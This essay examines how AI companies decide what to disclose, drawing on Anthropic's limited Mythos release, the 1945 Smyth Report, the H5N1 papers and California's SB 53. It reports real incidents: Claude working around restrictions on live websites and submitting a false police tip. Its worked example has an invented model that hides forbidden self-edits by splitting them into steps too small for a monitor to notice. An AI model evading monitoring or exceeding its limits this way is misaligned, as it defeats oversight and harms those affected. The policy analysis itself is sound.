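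Some evidence suggests that the head start helped. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reportedly used its early access to fix 271 flaws, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). The paper also models the contest between attackers and defenders. In its main calculation, giving defenders early access reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. Early access also worked better than a full embargo, because an embargo prevents defenders outside the company from using the model.

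According to the system card, Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk didn't require the limited release. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. Its leaders limited the release out of caution, but another company with the same model and a similar policy could have put it on sale in April.

### Was it marketing?

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Altman runs one of Anthropic's main competitors, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the suspicion is reasonable, because calling a product too dangerous to sell implies that it is very powerful. Anthropic was also introducing the model to potential customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions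 more than 40 other organisations. The company promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model, and also set a price for it.

The best way to test the charge is to check whether the claims were true. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models can turn known flaws into attacks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

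The model was also better at this in other tests, though not always by a huge margin. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites one in which Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of 898 real flaws, and GPT-5.5 for 120. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up" over earlier models.

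It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had paid for a lot of extra searching, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

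In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The quick release could mean that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, or that the new safeguards, which stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, were good enough and defenders had used their head start well. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because both would have looked much the same to them.

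The announcement was probably both good marketing and mostly accurate. Ding offers a reason to care about the motive even when a warning is true. In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a danger can warn the public. Defenders will respond, but a competitor may guess that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose, so it stays silent more often.

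Suppose 60% of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and the competitor will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the laboratory giving the warning is advanced. A warning is worth 7 to a laboratory, minus an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 6 and a less advanced one loses 2.

In equilibrium, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose 3 and warns if its cost is below 4, which happens 20% of the time. A less advanced one expects to lose 1 and warns 30% of the time. Because 60% × 20% equals 40% × 30%, half the warnings come from advanced laboratories. The competitor is then indifferent between speeding up and not, so neither side has a reason to change.

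If a reward such as publicity raises the value of warnings from 7 to 10.5, both kinds of laboratory warn one and a half times as often, but the competitor now speeds up after three quarters of warnings. Someone who checked the warnings would find that they were as accurate as before and came from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss that the race had sped up.

If a laboratory's only benefit from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory, its decision to warn is good evidence that the warning reduces the risk overall, because it has already weighed the danger of speeding up competitors. The decision is weaker evidence when the warning also brings publicity, customers or investment, because the laboratory might then warn even if speeding up competitors does more harm than defenders can prevent. Anthropic's announcement may well have made people safer,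 but the company's willingness to make it doesn't prove this.

### What different incentives bring out

A company that cares about safety has reason to disclose dangers and defences. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* said the model had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

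In one July incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". A public report on many incidents takes time to write, but a company can phone the people affected as soon as it finds out. For part of the delay, Anthropic hadn't yet noticed the problem, and shortening that part would have required better monitoring rather than faster publication.

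Competition encourages companies to publish good test scores and hide their methods. They may also limit what others can find out. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a rule against building competing products. News reports linked the decision to OpenAI's testing of the model. Another developer, Cohere, also restricts comparative testing in its terms. Companies have good reason to expect competitors to act on what they learn. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

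Investors want evidence of growth, and may get figures that the public had no other way to learn. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, in a securities filing shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public, said Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so these figures deserve more trust than a claim on social media. But they measure the amount of code, and progress need not increase in proportion. The staff who used Mythos Preview had estimated their own productivity gain at only four times.

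In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold some laws use to decide which models they cover. This disclosure is useful to policymakers because it suggests that such a threshold could miss very capable models. It also makes Anthropic look efficient and shows competitors that they may need less computing power than they thought.

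Kaplan's correction was public and covered most of a year's models. Anthropic had made a similar correction more casually in early 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below the same number and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) repeated this on a blog. Outsiders had been guessing at these numbers for years, and the company could have ended the guessing with a line in each system card.

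Competition gives companies a reason to keep research secret, but recruitment gives them a reason to publish, because many researchers want other scientists to know what they have done. A company that blocks too many papers may lose the people who wrote them. Companies that publish for this reason tend to reveal their methods, which are often the most sensitive part, while those that want to attract safety researchers may publish safety techniques. Charnock and colleagues suggest that openness could also encourage companies to handle their internal models more responsibly, because they want to be seen as the best in the industry.

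Fear of lawsuits can encourage companies to disclose risks but also make their disclosures less informative. A company that doesn't warn customers about a known danger may be liable for the harm, so its lawyers will want a warning. But they may also want it to be vague, since an injured customer could use a detailed account of what the company knew as evidence. The result can be a long list of possible risks, with no indication of which ones the company has actually seen.

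### When several companies know the same thing

A company can also lose control of the decision if others have made the same discovery, because any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much publication even if everyone is trying to do good, because whoever most overestimates the benefits will publish.

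Suppose five companies have found the same dangerous training method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. More generally, if N companies each have a chance p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

AI companies probably don't decide independently. Their employees change jobs, read the same research and hear the same arguments, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, accepted in a footnote that real holders would probably share some information. Changing the assumptions makes a big difference:

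| Assumption about the five companies | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| They decide independently, with a 10% chance each | 41% |
| They form two independent groups whose members always agree, with a 10% chance per group | 19% |
| All five always agree, with a 10% chance of publishing | 10% |
| They decide independently, but fear of coming second raises each chance to 20% | 67% |

Shared opinions make publication less likely if each company's own chance of publishing stays at 10%. But they also make companies less likely to point out each other's mistakes. Competition can make publication more likely, as in the last row, because a company that expects someone else to publish soon may want the credit.

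Counting only companies may also understate the risk, since employees can leak. If 200 people know about the method and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 18%.

Companies that hold the same sensitive information can reduce the risk that one of them misjudges the harm and publishes it, if each considers what the others' silence implies. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a company's decision matters only if all the others stay silent. Their silence suggests that they think publication is harmful, so the company should doubt its own judgement. But if every company reasons this way, they will all stay silent whatever they believe, and their silence will no longer be evidence of what they think.

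In the essay's model, the solution is for a holder who favours publication to publish only some of the time. With 15 holders who are each right 75% of the time, and mistakes in either direction equally bad, the right frequency is about 15%. Someone then publishes a harmful paper 43% of the time, instead of 99% if they all follow their own opinions, but a useful paper stays secret 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

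One problem with voting, according to the 2013 paper, is that outsiders can't vote on whether to publish a secret unless someone tells them what it is. The paper also warns that helping people who hold a secret to act together can strengthen groups that are already too powerful. AI companies that agreed to keep dangerous methods secret might also find it convenient to keep quiet about embarrassing incidents.

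A vote among insiders can also give the wrong answer. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the secret history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers. Most of the officials who could have leaked it presumably thought it should stay secret, so a vote among them would have kept it from the public. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, which *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses against them. They reply that people may once have been too obedient, so that some rashness helped, and that scientists today are more independent.

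If any one reviewer can block publication, a company with many reviewers could withhold a lot of useful research even if every reviewer were careful and honest. Suppose a useful safety paper needs approval from five reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one will reject it is 41%.

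## Separating policy information from technical secrets

In 1945, the US government was about to use a weapon that few people outside the Manhattan Project knew existed, and it had to decide which parts of the project to describe in public. On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published an official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, usually called the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report's censors worked from a written test of what they could release, and parts of that test are still useful for deciding what to disclose about AI projects.

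### Who wanted the Smyth Report

Smyth chaired Princeton's physics department and worked for the bomb project. In Smyth (1962), *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, he recalled discussing a public report in autumn 1943 with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and then with James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, supported the idea. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, commissioned Smyth to write the report in 1944.

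Smyth wrote in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that citizens are responsible for their nation's policy and can act wisely only if they are informed. He didn't expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain it to everyone else.

Groves wanted the report to mark the boundary between what people who had worked on the project could discuss and what they had to keep secret. There were about 500,000 of them, and he feared that secrecy would collapse through many small leaks if none of them knew what they could say. Once the report was published, they could talk about anything in it, and could expect prosecution for revealing anything else. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, traces this idea to Groves's earlier mistake of trying to keep the local press from learning anything about the plutonium plant at Hanford,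 Washington. Groves found that reporters who got no information dug up a lot of it themselves, while those who got a little were usually satisfied. As Smyth remarked, the report was therefore supported both by people who wanted to release as much as possible and by people who wanted to release as little as possible.

Smyth wrote a very full draft and left the cutting for later. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) quotes his letters to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. He said he expected the censors to remove some critical comments, such as one about the choice of site, but had included them to record in the draft that people had held those opinions. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, then checked the text paragraph by paragraph.

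The British, who were partners in the project, had doubts about publishing but agreed to it. On 9 August President Truman heard the arguments at the White House and approved the release. According to Bush's memoirs, Truman said he regretted having to make such decisions.

### The release test

The earliest written version of the rules dates from May 1945. They contain three groups of conditions, which can be called usefulness, obviousness and low value to a bomb-maker:

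- **Usefulness:** the information is important for a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or it is of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- **Obviousness:** competent scientists generally know it already, or could deduce or guess it from what they know and the fact that the project succeeded.
- **Low value to a bomb-maker:** it has no real bearing on producing atomic bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. "Small" meant 15 people, no more than five of them senior.

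Historical accounts differ on how these groups fit together. Quist, in *Declassifying Classified Information*, explains that an item had to meet at least one condition in every group. But the rules as Quist quotes them have "and" after the usefulness conditions and "or" after the obviousness conditions. The natural reading is

useful and (obvious or of low value to a bomb-maker).

Wellerstein also treats obviousness and low value as alternatives. Grouping the words as "(useful and obvious) or of low value" would make little sense for a short public report, because the censors would have had to accept any harmless, trivial detail.

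The choice of reading affects what the public could learn. No physicist could have deduced from theory that the government had built a plutonium plant at Hanford, so the plant's location would have failed the test under Quist's stricter reading. It passes under the looser one, because knowing the location doesn't help anyone make plutonium. The published report describes the sites, which fits the looser reading, although Truman had already announced them on 6 August.

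At the end of July, officials tightened one of the obviousness conditions, changing "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced". This change could matter a lot in a close case, though Wellerstein calls the changes very slight. The new wording let the censors hold back anything that a rival could deduce but might plausibly miss.

The test has two good features. It first requires some benefit to the public or science, so being harmless isn't enough for a detail to be included. It also takes into account how hard the information would be for someone else to find, not only how important it is. The main weakness is the imaginary college laboratory, because a hostile government could spend far more than a college. The condition therefore protected some information that such a government could easily have found for itself.

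### What the censors cut

Smyth told Oppenheimer in April 1945 that the report would state the problem of designing the weapon but leave out the attempts to solve it. Nuclear physics could stay, but Groves wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, on the grounds that an average scientist couldn't do the work without materials that were unavailable outside the project. Smyth admitted he wasn't entirely sure how to apply this.

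The Smyth Report's chapter on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the kind of uranium that bombs need, explains the principle and gives some basic calculations. But according to Wellerstein, it gives no hint of how the project made the barriers that the gas passed through, or how it kept the gas from corroding the plant. The project prevented corrosion by coating everything in nickel. Smyth thought that details like the barriers were enormously valuable to anyone building a bomb but added little to a reader's understanding of the project as a whole.

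Fission in a reactor produces xenon, which absorbs neutrons and nearly stopped the Hanford plant from working. Smyth also listed this effect among the secrets that the report had kept, but the first published version alluded to it in one sentence. Groves had the sentence removed before Princeton University Press published its edition. The removal created an attention hazard, because Soviet translators compared the two versions, noticed the omission, and concluded that the effect was important.

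### Did it give too much away?

The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies of its translation of the Smyth Report and distributed them to its scientists and engineers. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the report a serious breach of security in 1947. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, thought it was invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because it showed which approaches could succeed. But he also thought publishing it was wise on balance, since total silence would have led to leaks.

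Smyth defended the report in 1962. He argued that the main disclosure was the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb was possible. Scientists everywhere already knew the basic principles, so any large industrial country could eventually build one. The United States never officially released information on the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet Union still built one quickly. He added that without the report, Americans could hardly have had the public debate that put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946.

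Smyth wasn't a neutral judge of his own report, and he conceded that nobody could measure how much it had helped other countries. He thought that by 1962 a delay of a few months, or even a year or two, didn't seem very important, though it might have in 1946. But his point about the debate is strong. In February 1945 Albert Engel had to threaten an investigation to get a rough list of costs. Six months later, any member of Congress could read how the project had worked and who had run it.

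### A history of physics

The cuts also made the bomb look misleadingly like the work of physicists, because the censors could release physics more easily than chemistry or engineering. In mid-1944, the physics divisions at Los Alamos had only about 20% of the laboratory's staff, compared with 22% in chemistry and 28% in engineering and ordnance, according to figures that Wellerstein cites. Later histories and films have mostly followed the report's emphasis on physics.

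Graham (2025) argues in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* that this was deliberate, and that the government designed the report to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied that the report was accurate and showed where the secrecy lines were. He seems right that "misinformation" is the wrong word. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose research Graham uses, gave a less dramatic explanation, attributing the report's contents to both security rules and Smyth's own idea of interesting science. Wellerstein thinks that people have underrated the second cause, since physicists had started the project and dominated its leadership.

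Accurate statements can still mislead if the omissions are one-sided. An AI company that publishes dozens of test scores, but nothing about how its staff check the model's work, may leave legislators thinking that safety is mainly about test scores. One remedy is to state what is missing. In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth warned that secrecy had affected both the content and the emphasis, and the chapter on the bomb opens with a similar warning. But the chapter on diffusion has no note that information about barriers or corrosion is missing. A company could do better by including a short note in each section, such as "we have left out how the monitoring software works". The note has to stay general, or it will point attackers to the gap.

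### What do competitors already know?

The California Report treats public disclosure, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection as complementary ways to make AI companies more transparent. It suggests dealing with trade secrets by considering what competitors already know.

This resembles the obviousness conditions of 1945. If every serious competitor knows roughly how much computing power a company used to train its model, keeping the figure from the public mainly shields the company from questions and does little to protect its lead.

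A regulator may find it hard to judge what a company's competitors already know, because the company asking for secrecy knows the most about them and has a reason to understate their knowledge. The regulator could ask several companies separately, or researchers who have recently changed jobs, as far as their contracts allow.

The test also works only for commercial secrets. Five AI companies might all know how to get past a common safeguard when criminals don't. Publishing the method wouldn't make any of the five lose its lead, but it could do a lot of harm. To judge an information hazard, officials have to ask what attackers already know.

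### A list of questions for internal models

Charnock and colleagues take a more practical approach and list what a company should disclose about models it uses internally. They include any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. A company therefore couldn't escape the questions by putting the model on sale. The questions fall into four categories, each with its own risks:

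| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on research tests, and how internal models differ from public ones | Reveals research strategy and may speed up competitors | Tell regulators first and publish summary figures |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and for how long they work without human direction | Reveals working methods and new uses | Publish broad types of task and give reviewers the details |
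| Safeguards | What monitoring exists, and how the company has tried to defeat it | Shows attackers or a misaligned model where the weaknesses are | Publish a redacted account and send the rest through secure channels |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, and how staff report problems | Exposes poor procedures and lets companies excuse themselves by pointing to worse competitors | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

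The usage questions are probably the most original. A company would report whether its models usually work alone for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. A legislator who learned that people review 5% of the changes instead of 95% would understand much better how much control people have, and the number would probably not help anyone build a model.

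Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies won't want to answer every question, so they recommend starting with four: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models broadly differ from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training system's code human experts review. This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves out who can use the model and who can stop it, which anyone worried about a small group gaining too much power would want to know early.

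Their proposal for handling embarrassing governance problems is also debatable. They suggest that reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential so that companies would be more candid. This may improve safety inside the company, but it also hides policy information from the public to spare the company embarrassment, which isn't a valid reason on its own. A compromise would be to let the company fix the problem first and then require a public account of what had been wrong.

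The framework leaves each company to decide which answers to publish and which to give only to regulators. The 1945 test could help companies decide if "producing atomic bombs" were replaced with "copying or misusing the model".

### Summaries, aggregation, delay and tiers

Once a company has found the sensitive part of a document, it can use several techniques to release the rest. The simplest is to summarise. A good summary lets a reader reach the same decision as someone who has read the whole document. For most purposes, "Our model hid forbidden actions in fewer than 1% of long runs" is specific enough to do this, but "We observed some behaviours of interest" is too vague.

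Aggregation means combining figures so that no single sensitive number appears. A company might report the average share of its computing power that went to internal models over three months, instead of the share for each month. This can fail if the periods overlap. Suppose the average for January to March is 40%, and the average for February to April is 50%. Both periods contain February and March, so the whole difference comes from replacing January with April:

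April − January = 3 × 50 − 3 × 40 = 30 percentage points.

A competitor who knows January's share was 30% can work out that April's was 60%. The company can prevent this by reporting on separate quarters or giving a range, such as "between a third and two thirds".

Delay works if information becomes less dangerous faster than it becomes less useful. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* describes how, after World War II, a committee under Tolman sorted the Manhattan Project's remaining secrets into three classes. The committee recommended releasing some immediately and keeping others, such as the number of bombs, until the threat of atomic war had really fallen. For those in between, the release date would depend on how likely and how close another war seemed. An AI company could similarly tie publication to an event, such as the repair of a flaw or a competitor's release of an equally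 capable model. It should also set a deadline, since the event may never happen. A long delay is a bad choice for information that people need for an imminent decision.

Tiered disclosure preserves more information than the other techniques, but the company has to trust every reader in the middle tier. It also does little for the public unless those readers can say openly whether the public summary is fair.

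### One finding, sentence by sentence

Return to the invented company whose model took over most of its research in May. In July, its safety team sends managers a short internal report about a problem. The managers could sort it like this, where "secret" means that the information stays inside the company:

| Sentence in the internal report | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Since May, the model has done most of our research. | Public | This tells rivals that such a model is possible, but without it legislators can't understand the rest. |
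| In June it hid forbidden changes to its own instructions in 3 of 400 long runs. | Public | People need to know how often the safeguards failed, and the figure doesn't explain how. |
| It split each change into steps too small for our monitor to notice. | Regulator only | A regulator needs this to judge the repair, but a disloyal employee could copy the trick. |
| An employee found out by chance, 19 days after the first case. | Public | This is only embarrassing. |
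| A second monitor has since caught 46 of 50 staged attempts. | Public | Readers can see that the repair is incomplete. |
| The four attempts it missed all used the tool named in Annex A. | Regulator only | This describes a weakness that still exists. |
| The problem began when we started rewarding the model for finishing long projects. | Regulator only | Other companies may be making the same mistake, so the regulator can warn them before the company publishes this. |
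| The exact reward settings are in Annex B. | Secret | They would help a rival copy the training and would add little to most readers' understanding of the risk. |
| The head of research kept the model in use, although two safety staff objected. | Public | Citizens need to know who decides and whether anyone disagreed. The objectors' names can stay out. |

The company can publish five of the nine sentences almost unchanged. If it kept the whole report secret because of the other four, it would hide mostly policy information.

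The public statement might read: "Since May, our newest model has done most of our research. In June it hid forbidden changes to its own instructions in 3 of 400 long runs. An employee discovered this by chance 19 days after the first case. A second monitor has caught 46 of 50 staged attempts. The head of research kept the model in use, although two safety staff objected. We have given the regulator details of how the model avoided detection and what we think caused the problem."

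Careful people could sort some sentences differently. If competitors already reward their models in the same way, the sentence about rewards could be public from the start. Someone more worried about disloyal employees might replace "46 of 50" with "most". FAS's *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information* discusses a 2011 paper by Dallas Boyd, who thought uncertainty about harm was perhaps the greatest obstacle to handling sensitive information well. Because often nobody can say definitely that a fact is dangerous, the company should record its reason for each decision so that a reviewer can challenge it later.

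### Where separation fails

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can be revealing together. After reading the Smyth Report, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who hadn't worked on the bomb held seminars to work out its physics and wrote a book from their notes. Mark Goodman, whose father was the group's youngest member, described this in a reply to Graham's article. Security concerns delayed the book from 1946 to 1948, and the group agreed to leave out implosion, which set off the Nagasaki bomb by squeezing its plutonium. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb later raised the same problem.

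An AI company can reveal a number it never published if others can calculate it from separate disclosures. Suppose the company reports that 60% of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal work. A separate document for investors lets a competitor estimate that customers use the equivalent of 40,000 chips. Those chips are the other 40%, so the company must be using about 100,000 in total, 60,000 of them internally. To catch this, whoever approves a new statement has to compare it with everything the company has already published. AI models make both this check and outsiders' calculations easier.

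Safety advice can reveal the flaw it is meant to protect people from. If a company urgently tells customers to stop letting its model read incoming email, attackers will guess that they can manipulate the model by email. Attackers can also learn from a silent software update by comparing the old and new versions. In December 2026, officials' advice to move quickly to newer encryption standards similarly suggested where the newly found weaknesses were. The usual response is to distribute the protection as widely as possible before explaining it, but some people will always be slow to install an update.

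The hardest case is a claim whose evidence must stay secret. Suppose a company announces that its model can break into the control systems of power stations. The most convincing proof would be a working attack, which the company shouldn't publish, so the public can't tell whether the claim is exaggerated. The worked example has a milder version of this problem, because outsiders can't check the figure of 46 out of 50 without seeing the staged attempts. Charnock and colleagues accept that a report alone is difficult to verify, though they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic for a company that is about to sell shares or wants to avoid new regulation.

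### The bird flu papers

In 2011, biologists had to decide whether they could publish a conclusion without its methods. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams had sent their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

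In December 2011, an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Researchers and health officials with a good reason to see those details could still get them. The case looked well suited to this kind of tiered disclosure. Governments needed to know that the virus might become able to spread between people, so that they could prepare vaccines and decide whether laboratories should do such experiments, but they didn't need to know how to produce it.

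The middle tier, a section kept for selected readers, was the problem. Laboratories in many countries tracked flu in birds, and some of them wanted to know which genetic changes to look for. But nobody had a list of trustworthy recipients, a quick way to check requests, or the power to punish a leak. The restricted section might also lose the exemption from American export rules that published research usually has, and freedom of information requests could have reached copies held by government agencies. The NSDD-189 directive required officials either to classify fundamental research or to leave it unrestricted, and the board was trying to restrict it without classifying it.

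Publishing only the conclusions also made misunderstandings hard to correct, which its supporters may not have expected. Much of the early alarm was based on the belief that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. He later explained that those ferrets hadn't died, but people who had heard the conclusion couldn't check the details in the paper.

In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export permit before sending his final version to *Science*. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

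Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm, but this doesn't show that publishing them was safe, because such an attack would be rare in any case. The dispute is better evidence for arranging restricted access early. The board had to create a group of trusted readers after the papers were finished, when reviewers and colleagues had already seen drafts. An AI company can choose its external reviewers, sign confidentiality agreements and set up secure access months before it knows what its model will do.

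## What disclosure laws require and what they let companies redact

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires companies to publish some information about their most powerful AI models and send some of the rest to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which keeps it from the public. California has therefore chosen a trusted reader in advance, whereas the board that reviewed the bird flu papers had to look for trusted readers at short notice. The law took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in January 2027, and the EU has a code of practice on many of the same subjects.

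*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators risk writing bad rules if they act early, because the technology changes quickly, but they risk leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later.

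### Who has to disclose

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers that have trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from one of certain causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without real human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

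If Jared Kaplan's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the law's threshold, so Anthropic wasn't required to publish a report when it released them. Anthropic usually publishes system cards anyway, but a more secretive company with equally efficient training could choose not to. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

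### What the public gets

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The company can make material changes to the framework, even to relax its safeguards because a competitor has done so, but within 30 days it must publish the new version and explain the change.

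The company largely decides what its framework contains. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so its lawyers have good reason to keep its promises few and vague.

The other public document is a transparency report, which is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. It gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain all of this.

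Deploying a model means making it available for outsiders to use, so using a model only inside the company doesn't trigger a transparency report. The hypothetical company whose model began doing most of its research in May, with no launch planned, wouldn't have to publish one.

### What goes to the state

SB 53 deals with internal models mainly through reports to OES. Every three months, a large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells OES in writing. If the invented company sent a summary on 30 April, just before its model took over the research, the next one would be due at the end of July. Charnock and colleagues wanted an earlier report whenever internal use changed significantly, but SB 53 does not require one.

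Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only if they cause harm, such as an injury resulting from a company losing control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. This counts even without harm if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

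If an employee of the invented company discovered on 24 June that the model had been hiding forbidden changes to its own instructions, the report would be due by 9 July. But the company might argue that the changes were too minor to make a catastrophe more likely, and not send a report. The false murder tip that Claude submitted in July 2026 would almost certainly not need to be reported, because nobody was hurt and it didn't make a catastrophe more likely.

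Definitions like this have already mattered in Europe, where the AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

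California exempts the incident reports and the summaries about internal use from public records requests because, the legislature says, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. OES can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether legislators can see them.

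From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Because the law covers so few companies, these reports may have to be very vague. If OES described even one unusual incident in detail, people in the industry could probably guess whose model it was.

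SB 53 doesn't require a public report on the internal-use summaries, even an anonymised one. Before a launch, the invented company wouldn't have to publish any of its safety team's report, even the sentences that were safe to release. After a launch, the company's summary of risk assessments might include the hidden changes, but the company probably wouldn't have to say that two safety staff had objected to keeping the model in use.

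### The redaction clause

SB 53 lets a developer redact documents it publishes under the law when this is "necessary" to protect public safety, its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or US national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted ground. The permitted grounds are close to the usual three for withholding information about AI, but a company can redact something for national security even if no official has classified it.

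The company must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. A helpful note might read, "We have removed two paragraphs on how our monitor detects hidden changes, because they would help a disloyal employee avoid it." It is unclear whether a note that only said "removed for security reasons" would satisfy the clause.

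The five-year rule preserves evidence in case of a dispute, but SB 53 doesn't name anyone who can ask to see the unredacted text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need other grounds to sue.

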